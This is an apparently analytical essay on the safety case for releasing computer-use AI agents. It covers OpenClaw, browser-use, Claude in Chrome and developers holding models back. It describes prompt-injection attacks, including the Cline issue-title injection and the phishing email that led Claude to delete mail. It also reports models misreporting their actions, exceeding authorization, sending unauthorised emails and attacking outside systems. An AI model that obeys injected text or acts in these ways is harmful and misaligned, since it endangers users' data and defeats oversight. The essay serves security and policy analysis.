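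Users also made mistakes that no improvement in the model could have fixed. Some left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of these pages in a brief search and warned that outsiders could use misconfigured ones to read the agent's passwords and months of private messages. By August 2026 the number was much larger. *ASTELD* (2026) gives reported totals of about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, more than 30,000 with material security risks and more than 15,000 that an attacker could directly take over through known flaws. It also counts over 100 security advisories within five months of OpenClaw becoming popular. The number of advisories partly reflects how many researchers were examining the code, which is one advantage of making it public, but that does not explain the number of vulnerable machines.

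OpenClaw users can also install "skills", add-ons that other people write to connect it to more programs. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) cites an audit of agent skills that found security vulnerabilities in about 26 per cent of community-contributed tools. It also says that users can turn off both the sandbox and the check that a plug-in is genuine. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls such agents "insecure by default" because they mix trusted and untrusted input, act on their own, accept extensions and have privileged access to the system. Each of those features also helped attract users, so a safer default would have made the product less useful.

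Some people had OpenClaw installed on their computers without choosing or configuring it. On 28 January 2026 an attacker opened a bug report for Cline, an AI programming assistant, with an instruction hidden in the title. Cline's developers had set up an automatic process that passed such titles to Claude, and the instruction told Claude to install a package from the attacker's repository. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers. This account comes from the security firm grith.ai, as relayed by Krebs on Security.

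### The safer versions

Large companies treated OpenClaw's popularity as an opportunity. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "every company needs an OpenClaw strategy" and presented NemoClaw, a bundle of software meant to make agents more reliable, transparent and secure. Tech Brew's *The race to create the new, safer OpenClaw* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, announced agents it pitched as more secure than OpenClaw. Anthropic let Claude control a Mac directly that month, and Meta bought Moltbook, a social network where OpenClaw agents posted to one another.

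OpenClaw became popular with few safeguards, its failures became public, and companies then sold protection against them. This was a kind of race over safety, but it differed from the one Anthropic had described because customers' fear drove it more than any careful developer's example. Being more secure than OpenClaw is also a low standard, and Tech Brew doubted whether the new products were reliable enough for businesses. It reported that an agent at Meta had recently bypassed four identity checks and exposed sensitive data.

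OpenClaw strongly supports a limited version of the replaceability claim, that someone will eventually release an agent without adequate safeguards. O'Reilly thought the economics made widespread adoption "inevitable regardless of the security tradeoffs involved". But OpenClaw came out thirteen months after the first launch, and browser-use, which came out within days, could not operate a desktop. Neither project shows that the public would otherwise have had an equivalent of Anthropic's agent in October 2024. An agent without adequate safeguards is also a weak reason for a careful company to launch its own, unless people use the safer one instead. By March 2026 ChatGPT's browser agent had reportedly fallen below one million users while OpenClaw was spreading quickly. OpenClaw was free and could do more, so its lack of safeguards may not have been what attracted people, but safer alternatives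 had not removed the demand for it.

The projects are stronger evidence against the example-setting claim. browser-use's founders could have copied Anthropic's advice from the start, and OpenClaw's creator could also have copied confirmation requests and monitoring from Operator. Both released products that left most of this to the user. A defender can fairly reply that Anthropic hoped to influence other frontier laboratories, which have reputations, lawyers and large customers, and that a few people publishing free code can't be expected to do the same. But this limits the claim to frontier laboratories, and an example will have the least effect on the riskiest projects if the least careful developers are also the least likely to follow it.

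### What model suppliers could have done

Most open-source agents relied on closed models at first, so the companies selling those models had some influence over the agents. The most useful thing these companies can do is train their models to resist prompt injection, because the training protects every customer, whatever software they use. Anthropic has described such improvements to Claude for browser agents, and a person who connects OpenClaw to Claude benefits without changing any settings. However, training does not protect a control page left open to the internet, and it did not prevent the attack on Cline, which began with a successful prompt injection into a Claude session.

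A supplier could also look for agents in its API traffic and apply extra checks to them. This is fairly easy with browser-use's default settings, because the library sends the model standard instructions that a classifier could learn to recognise. But users can replace those instructions, and anyone can edit the code. The supplier would also have trouble telling a reckless user from a sensible one. One of Browser Use's customers, for example, wanted the agent to search the customer's own system, built in 2001, and download data from it. The requests would look much the same whether the agent ran on an isolated machine or on a laptop full of private email.

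Cutting off careless users of the free library would have been harder than cutting off Manus, because each user brings their own account with a model supplier. A supplier would have had more power over Browser Use's hosted service, because one company runs it and pays for the models. Library users can change supplier by editing a line or two of code. Browser Use's *Supported Models* lists more than 15 suppliers, and one of them, OpenRouter, gives access to over 300 models through a single API. If Anthropic alone had imposed strict conditions, many of these users would probably have moved to OpenAI or Google within an hour.

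Closed-model suppliers acting together could have done more, especially early on. In February 2025 Müller said people liked using browser-use with DeepSeek and Qwen models, but that Llama, Meta's open-weight model, often had trouble with the required reply format. A joint restriction would therefore have left users with fewer and perhaps less reliable models, but it would not have stopped them. It would be less effective now that Browser Use publishes a model trained for browser tasks and supports recent open-weight models such as Kimi K3. The closed suppliers' best chance to insist on safeguards was in the first months after October 2024, when they were competing to release their own agents.

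## Anthropic's later agents, released after its rivals'

Anthropic first offered ordinary subscribers a browser agent on 26 August 2025, ten months after the first launch and seven months after Operator. By then it was behind several rivals. Besides Google, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) names Perplexity, with its Comet browser, and Microsoft, with Copilot in the Edge browser. Anthropic now made the replaceability claim openly, but it gave the agent to far fewer people than in 2024 and published much more about how the agent could fail. Because the same company developed them, the later agents help show whether Anthropic learned anything from the first launch that made them safer.

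### The Chrome pilot

Claude for Chrome, since renamed Claude in Chrome, is an extension that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms in the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* calls browser-using AI "inevitable" and says the company's safety work is especially urgent because such agents "are already emerging". This is Anthropic's clearest use of the "others will release it anyway" argument for an agent launch. The argument was easier to defend than in October 2024 because rivals' agents were already on sale. VentureBeat took Anthropic's statement as a sign of competitive pressure.

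However, Anthropic claimed less in this passage than it first appears. It called these agents inevitable because so much work happens in browsers that a model able to use one is much more useful. This explains why people want such agents, but not when any particular rival would release one. Anthropic concluded from its rivals' products that safety work was urgent, which is a reason to study defences and only indirectly a reason to release another agent. It did connect the release to safety work by promising to share what it learned with anyone building a browser agent on its API.

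Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, and asked for people whose work was not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Users could grant or withdraw access to each website, and Claude asked for confirmation before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked sites with financial services, adult content or pirated content. An experimental "autonomous mode" removed most confirmations but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. The 2024 beta had been open to any developer and had left it to them to add confirmations.

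Anthropic also published an attack success rate, which it had not done for the first launch. It tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, all in autonomous mode, so no user could step in. The success rate fell from 23.6 per cent to 11.2 per cent with the new defences. In one attack, an email claiming to be from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene". Before the new defences, Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first; with them, it recognised the email as probable phishing. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields hidden in a page's code, the success rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

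Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate". Two days earlier he had predicted that nobody could build a browser extension of this kind safely. He credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks and thought its approach the most "open-eyed" he had seen, but he did not believe ordinary users could make good decisions about those risks. His objection stands even though most pages contain no attack and users who kept the confirmations on might have stopped some attacks, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people and needs only a few of their agents to follow it.

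The same tests reflect badly on the 2024 product. Anthropic did not consider the extension ready for general release, even though it found that the extension's 11.2 per cent was an improvement on its older computer-use tool, which any developer could still use. The stricter limit on the extension made sense because it worked in a browser with the user's own accounts, whereas Anthropic had told developers to isolate the older tool.

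### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to its other paid plans on 18 December, less than four months after the pilot began. In that time it also added scheduled tasks and the ability to work across several tabs, both of which make an agent harder to monitor.

To support the November expansion, Anthropic published a new set of results. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and combined techniques already known to work. Anthropic ran the test on four models, first on their own, then with the pilot's original safeguards and then with improved ones. These were the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

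| Model | No added safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

On this test, better safeguards reduced the rate more than a better model did. Improving the safeguards around Sonnet 4 reduced the rate from 10.7 to 2.0 per cent. Keeping the original safeguards but replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5, the strongest of the four, reduced it only to 7.6 per cent.

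Anthropic acknowledged that even 1 per cent was a "meaningful risk". A persistent attacker poses a greater risk than that, because the rate applies to a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of working, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since some pages are much easier to exploit than others, but the rate per scenario can still be far higher than the rate per attempt.

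Anthropic moved the extension out of beta in August 2026, announcing the change in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Customers on paid plans already had the extension, so the main change was to how it worked. By default, Claude now acts without asking the user to approve every step, although users can go back to approving actions themselves. Before each action runs, a classifier compares it with the user's original request and blocks it if the two do not match. Anthropic's safety guide adds that a flagged action may instead wait for the user's approval. This design resembles the critic that Google had described for Chrome eight months earlier. Separate detectors, called probes, scan each page or email and warn Claude if the text looks like an injection.

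Anthropic supported this increase in autonomy with two tests, one of which it had first developed around the time of the pilot. In that test, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, all 2026 models, even without probes or classifiers. Anthropic then retired the test, since a test that every new model passes cannot show whether the next one is better. These results are not strictly comparable with those from November, because Anthropic had since let the models reason before acting and had changed its grading, partly to remove false positives.

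The replacement test uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Before any added safeguards, these attacks succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8 per cent against Opus 5. With the current probes and classifier, none succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic judged low-severity. These percentages exclude attempts in which Claude never opened the page with the injected text.

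Another result from the new test makes the near-zero rates less reassuring. The strongest safeguards available in November 2025 cut the attacks' success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent. On the earlier test, which used weaker attacks, Anthropic's improved safeguards had cut the same model's rate from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. Anthropic itself calls prompt injection "a moving target", and the current safeguards may do just as badly against whatever red-teamers or criminals invent next.

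### What outsiders found

All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and independent tests of the complete Chrome product are scarce. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five products of this type, but not Claude in Chrome. All five sometimes carried private data from one website to another, which ordinary browsers prevent a page's own code from doing. In some cases this happened without any attack. For example, an agent asked to summarise a page might include private text from another site embedded in that page and then post the summary. A low attack success rate would not rule out this kind of leak.

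There is more evidence on the models than on the extension. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) measured indirect attacks on agents doing legal work, where injected text could redirect a confidential email or insert a damaging admission into a court filing. The attacks succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 9.5 per cent against Opus 4.6, a later and larger model, in Anthropic's own agent software. The rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 66.2 per cent. When Opus 4.6 ran inside OpenClaw, its rate rose only to 12.5 per cent, so most of its resistance appears to come from the model itself.

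These rates depend heavily on who chooses the attacks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports a 73 per cent success rate against Sonnet 4.5 for OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 hand-made attacks. Anthropic's documentation for its next model, Sonnet 4.6, gives rates by scenario of 49.36 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. With the 13.8 per cent from November and the 26.6 per cent from *DTap*, Sonnet 4.5 has four very different rates. The improvement from one model to the next is therefore better supported than any particular percentage.

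Security researchers have also found faults in the extension's own code. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported in March that Koi Security had found a flaw that let any website the user visited send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. A model trained to distrust text on web pages might not have resisted, because these instructions did not appear to come from a page. In August, the security company Zenity Labs presented attacks on Claude in Chrome and four rival products at the Black Hat conference. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the attacks could steal information and take over accounts without a click from the user. Zenity has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells security for AI agents, but a working demonstration is still evidence that low attack success rates on Anthropic's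 tests do not make the whole product safe.

It is less clear that Anthropic always acted on such reports. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* relays a complaint from Manifold Security, which said it had reported two vulnerabilities through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Fake clicks could get past a check meant to confirm that a real person had acted. Manifold found the vulnerable code unchanged after eight updates, including one in July 2026. This is one company's account, but learning from an early release makes an agent safer only if the developer fixes the flaws that others find.

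### Control of the whole desktop

On 23 March 2026, between the Chrome expansion and the general release, Anthropic let subscribers give Claude control of their desktops. The feature works in Claude Code, its programming agent, and in Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office tasks. It launched first on Macs, and The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) dates the Windows version to 3 April. Claude first looks for a direct connection to a service such as Slack or Google Calendar, then tries the browser, and clicks around the screen only if neither works.

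Anthropic called this a research preview, as it had the Chrome pilot, but any customer on its Pro or Max plan could use it. The Pro plan cost as little as $17 a month, according to VentureBeat.

The feature also lacked isolation, the main precaution Anthropic had recommended in 2024. Cowork already did its other work in a virtual machine, but desktop control runs outside it, on the user's real files and programs. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". An isolated agent could not have operated the programs customers wanted it to use, so Anthropic relied on other safeguards.

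Claude asks for permission before it uses each program, and Anthropic blocks trading and cryptocurrency programs by default. The user can block other programs and stop Claude at any time. Anthropic also scans the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, for signs of prompt injection. It trains Claude to avoid transferring money, deleting files and entering sensitive data, but warns that Claude may still do these things. The permissions also have gaps, since a link that Claude clicks in an email program may open in Chrome even if the user has never allowed Claude to use Chrome.

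Anthropic's guidance on supervision is contradictory. The company tells users to monitor Claude's work, especially early on, and strongly advises against using the feature for finances, legal documents or medical information. Yet Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) promoted the feature together with Dispatch, which lets people assign tasks from a phone, and suggested that Claude could work "while you're away". John Voorhees of the Apple news site MacStories tried Dispatch on the first day and found it was "about a 50/50 shot" whether a task would work. He thought Dispatch was not good enough to rely on away from his desk.

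Leaving the agent unattended carried risks besides prompt injection. *Domain-Conditioned Safety* cites a 2026 report in which Anthropic admitted that Claude Opus 4.6 was "too eager" and had sent emails without authorisation during coding sessions. No attacker was involved, so an attack success rate would not have included these mistakes.

Journalists linked the feature to OpenClaw, but Anthropic's announcement did not mention OpenClaw. *You Can Now Let Claude Take Over Your Computer* (Small, 2026) called the feature "Anthropic's answer to AI agents like OpenClaw". VentureBeat wrote that the timing was "not accidental", and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Lets Claude Use Personal Computers to Complete Tasks* relays a similar comparison from CNBC. The link is plausible, since OpenClaw had just shown that many people wanted such an agent, but the claim about Anthropic's motive comes from the press. If Anthropic's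 version drew people away from OpenClaw, the launch may have reduced the total risk. But VentureBeat quotes one person who was excited for "non-tech folks" who could not set up OpenClaw. Those people would not otherwise have had such an agent, so giving them one added to the risk.

Anthropic's stated reason was a version of the early-learning claim, that it was sharing the feature early to learn where it worked and where it fell short. But in October 2024, "early" meant that the model was still too weak to be very dangerous. By March 2026 the feature was unfinished, but the model behind it was far more capable, so the original argument no longer applied.

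### Where the improvement came from

Little of the measured progress can be traced to the 2024 launch. After developers had used the older tool for ten months, it still did worse on Anthropic's attack tests than a new Chrome extension that the company considered unready for general release. Anthropic wrote that it needed a pilot because internal testing could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious text appears in practice. If it had already learned these things from the 2024 beta, it would have had less need for the pilot. The beta was a poor way to learn them because Anthropic saw so little of how developers used it. Anthropic did not credit the beta with any particular defence in its announcements about the extension.

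The case is stronger for the pilot. Anthropic improved its safeguards during those three months, and the November results show a large effect on models that had not changed. Anthropic also said that it trains its models and safeguards using a library of attacks from real-world monitoring, outside red-teamers and its own automated attackers. But it has not said how many of those attacks came from monitoring. Its November account of the improvements describes simulated web pages, better classifiers and expert red-teaming, but does not mention any attack that a pilot user encountered.

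A pilot of that size would have turned up few embedded instructions. If 1,000 users each sent the agent to 20 pages a day for three months, it would have come across about 18 at the rate Khodayari and Acharya found on the web, and some of those would have been harmless. Email may contain more, and attackers may target people who use agents. Even so, Anthropic probably learned more from the pilot about its users than about its attackers, including which permissions users wanted and which warnings got in their way.

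Better models and paid testing account for much of the later progress. Opus 5 resisted the red-teamers' attacks far better than Opus 4.5, without outside safeguards. Anthropic trains this resistance by rewarding a model for refusing injected instructions in simulated web content. A company needs a working agent to do this, but it can build and attack one in private. OpenAI likewise used its own automated attacker to find a new class of attacks on Atlas.

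Developers can also have outsiders attack a model without selling it as an agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and frontier laboratories, in which people attacked 13 models, including Anthropic's, through a website. The two main rounds took place within two weeks and covered 37 kinds of harmful behaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports six runs of a competition on the same platform between late 2025 and August 2026, with scenarios that included computer use. These contests reproduce some of the variety of public use without putting anyone's real inbox at risk.

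They would not have exposed the faults that Koi and Manifold found, which were in the extension, not the model. Outsiders needed the actual software to find those faults, which is the best evidence that Anthropic could learn something from release that it had missed in private. This supports giving researchers a copy, which a limited preview can do, more than it supports releasing first or opening the product to everyone. Anthropic could strengthen the case for wider release by publishing how many attacks in its library came from real use and how many of those its own testers had missed.

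## When developers held models back

The replaceability claim is a prediction about what rivals will do if a cautious developer waits. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 and a much stronger model in early 2026, and OpenAI cancelled a release that autumn. These decisions help show how quickly rivals catch up, but because they concerned whole models, not computer use alone, they don't show when any rival would have released a computer-use agent.

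### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had the first Claude ready six to nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but kept it for safety research. Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and was wary even of demonstrating what its models could do. It released Claude in March 2023.

The public got a capable chatbot without Anthropic, which is consistent with the replaceability claim. But the public had to wait for one, and ChatGPT set off the commercial race at least half a year later than Anthropic could have. The value of this delay is harder to judge, because Anthropic could have done safety research on Claude while selling it. Anthropic's main gain from withholding Claude was that it did not start the race itself.

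Anthropic gave up the first launch in its most important market and let OpenAI become the best-known name in the business, but the loss was not permanent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (September 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race and "beating OpenAI at its own game", with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. Karpf meant this as a criticism, but it also bears on Amodei's view that a company needs commercial success to influence others. Four years after holding back, Anthropic was still successful enough to have that influence. A company with less patient investors might not have recovered.

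### Claude Mythos Preview

From April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of Anthropic, reports the statement. Only Anthropic knows how large the lead was, and Amodei has an interest in describing the sacrifice as large.

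Rivals soon came close. In results from May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the earlier trend on cyber-attack tasks. That suggests OpenAI was weeks rather than many months behind in this field. Amodei's general estimate is similar. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

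A gap of a few months supports the replaceability claim if all that matters is whether the public eventually gets the ability. The gap supports the claim much less if someone can use the time. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can fix it before attackers have an equally good tool for finding it, so restricting access may be worthwhile even if a rival releases a comparable model a few months later. Defenders don't get the same head start against prompt injection, because they can't repair every web page and email an agent might read. The developer can still use the delay, as OpenAI did when it built a monitor and had outsiders attack Operator before releasing it.

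Google later released its own models in a similar order. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to trusted cyber defence organisations, through its Fairwind Program, according to El Balad's *جوجل تطلق Gemini 4 Argon عالميا.. المميزات والأسعار وطريقة الاستخدام*. Subscribers had it by mid-October. The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, went to a limited group of defenders on 28 October and to paying customers on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that Fairwind has 650 partners and describes a long period of testing as "the norm" for frontier models.

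Google may have learned this from Anthropic, or it may have reached the same answer because its models had developed the same dangerous capability. Either way, the head start shrank, which shows that rivals can copy a precaution without accepting most of the delay that made it burdensome. Amodei says Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, whereas the defenders who received Carbon had it to themselves for 13 days.

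### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

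This was a general model, but OpenAI shelved it for faults that matter most in an agent. OpenAI had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex to handle more complex tasks with less human help. The main safeguard in most agent products is a user who reads what the agent tells them, and it fails when the agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

The other laboratories did not wait. Google announced Argon two days later, too soon to be a response, and had put Argon and Carbon on sale by 10 November. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) offered Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. According to Hindustan Times, he also said it illustrated "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ by a day). On 18 November Google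 followed with another model. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as frontier-level intelligence for coding and analysis at a lower cost.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, before Neon came out and two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems for a time, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber security risk and, for the first time in a public model, "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

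Customers who wanted a stronger model in October soon had a substitute, though an imperfect one at first. Argon scored below GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI already sold, on one test of long software projects, and below three competitors on a test of command-line work. By 10 November, Carbon led GPT-6 Astra by 59 points to 57 on a general index of AI ability. These results don't show how Carbon compared with GPT-6.1, which the public never had the chance to test.

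However, rivals offered similar abilities without necessarily having the same faults. If OpenAI had released a model that exceeded its instructions, that model's mistakes would have harmed its users regardless of what Google sold. Customers who used Argon instead were exposed to Argon's faults, which may have been milder or worse. The claim that others will release it anyway is therefore strongest when the danger comes from the ability itself, such as skill at breaking into computers, and much weaker when it comes from a defect in one developer's product. Computer-use agents pose both kinds of danger. They all have trouble with prompt injection, but some resist it far better than others. A developer that withholds an unusually vulnerable agent prevents some harm even when it has many competitors, unless its customers switch to something just as bad.

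### The argument as written policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy.

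Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and that the world might end up less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that the company did not feel that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

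The replaceability claim is only that waiting achieves nothing, but the policy goes further and states that waiting while others proceed could do harm. Whether it does depends on how long the developer waits and what it gives up. A laboratory that stops training for years may well lose its researchers and its knowledge of the newest systems. A laboratory that holds back one product loses very little of either, as OpenAI showed in the autumn, and can keep studying the product in private. The passage is therefore a serious argument against a developer pausing alone indefinitely, but it gives little reason to launch a particular agent in a particular month.

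Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards the old policy would have required at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to provide. For example, it cited a RAND report that described security able to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic chose not to define the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, although doing so would have let it keep its promise on paper.

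The revised policy has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risks acceptable. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a report on the remaining risk, including any gaps between the two lists. It kept a narrower commitment to delay, which applies when it has a significant lead over its competitors. If it goes ahead largely because its model adds little to the risk that others already create, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors.

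That approval rule turns the replaceability claim into company procedure. It sensibly ties the excuse to Anthropic's position in the race, so the excuse is weakest when Anthropic is ahead. The policy deals with catastrophic risks and would not have covered the first launch. But if Anthropic had applied the same principle to ordinary harms in October 2024, its lead would have counted against releasing first. Anthropic updated the policy again on 26 May 2026.

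A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had taken rivals' behavior into account in their own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also still protect its model better than the rival did. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one company applies them. According to the framework, Google's own adoption of it may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

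OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these on paper, because it applies only after a rival has released something. Anthropic's October 2024 footnote was looser, since it also covered a rival that was about to pass a danger threshold. Google's wording has no trigger and leaves the company to decide what counts as similar. Under OpenAI's standard, nobody could have used the argument to defend the first launch of a computer-use agent, because no frontier rival had yet released one.

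### The critics and the company's reply

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, called version 3.0 "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" and said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. She also thought the company had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harm, including ordinary chatbot errors. Her reading of Anthropic's motives is hard to test, but her criticism of its priorities fits the history of the computer-use beta fairly well, because Anthropic's finding that the model was safe enough to release had almost nothing to do with prompt injection.

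Others who worry about AI catastrophe objected that people had relied on the promise to pause in making important decisions, such as whether to work for the company. They also disliked the new test, which in many places requires a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, because Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. When a release matters enough to a company, it can nearly always find an argument that convinces itself. A rule that forbids the release is clumsier, but it applies even when everyone at the company wants to ignore it.

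In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views rather than the company's, an Anthropic employee responded to the charge that Anthropic had broken a promise. The employee argued that Anthropic had never bound itself in the way many people assumed, because the policy had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee conceded that it had been easy to get that impression. A commenter on another copy of the post pointed to an earlier text that promised to delay development "if needed" and mentioned no exception for what other groups were doing. The commenter thought it would be odd to read that exception into it. The employee is probably right about the letter of the policy, but that is a weaker answer to people who took the promise at face value. An example that rivals believe to be binding will also influence them more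 than one that isn't.

Anthropic also defended the policy's record, crediting the first version with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months and with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. If so, Anthropic's example worked best as a written safety commitment, and it didn't need an accompanying product launch.

### Amodei's call for coordination

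Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, its chief executive called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down together (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that summer without being asked to. He proposed that each company let independent evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement that included China.

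Anthropic would take only the first step alone. The second needs governments' help because it might conflict with competition law, although Amodei also said that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation is pending, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The essay is consistent with version 3.0, because if pausing alone is useless or worse, the obvious remedy is for developers to pause together.

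It is harder to reconcile with the early-learning claim. Amodei wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In October 2024 Anthropic had cited its model's weakness as a reason to release computer use. The two arguments can both be right if the 2024 Claude was strong enough to teach researchers something but still too weak to be dangerous. But that leaves only a short period in which early release teaches anything useful.

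Within days, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This pledge is one of the clearest cases of a rival matching an Anthropic safeguard, and Anthropic obtained it by making a promise, without launching anything. Elon Musk doubted that research would slow, but said companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself. He also rejected the premise behind much of Anthropic's reasoning, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulation changes what companies find it worthwhile to build.

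Amodei then took up the "race to the top" at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He described it as showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition for staff and customers spread them, and denied that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He accepted that the strategy works better for the leading company, though it still works to some extent from behind, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This comes close to rejecting the argument for launching first, at least as a general rule. If a company can set an example from second place, it has to show that the extra influence of going first justifies speeding up the field.

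In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, focused on the same admission. He argued that Anthropic induces its competitors both to race towards more powerful AI and to copy its safeguards. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best current safeguards are badly inadequate. Someone who thinks the safeguards are nearly good enough could accept his description and conclude that the trade is a good one.

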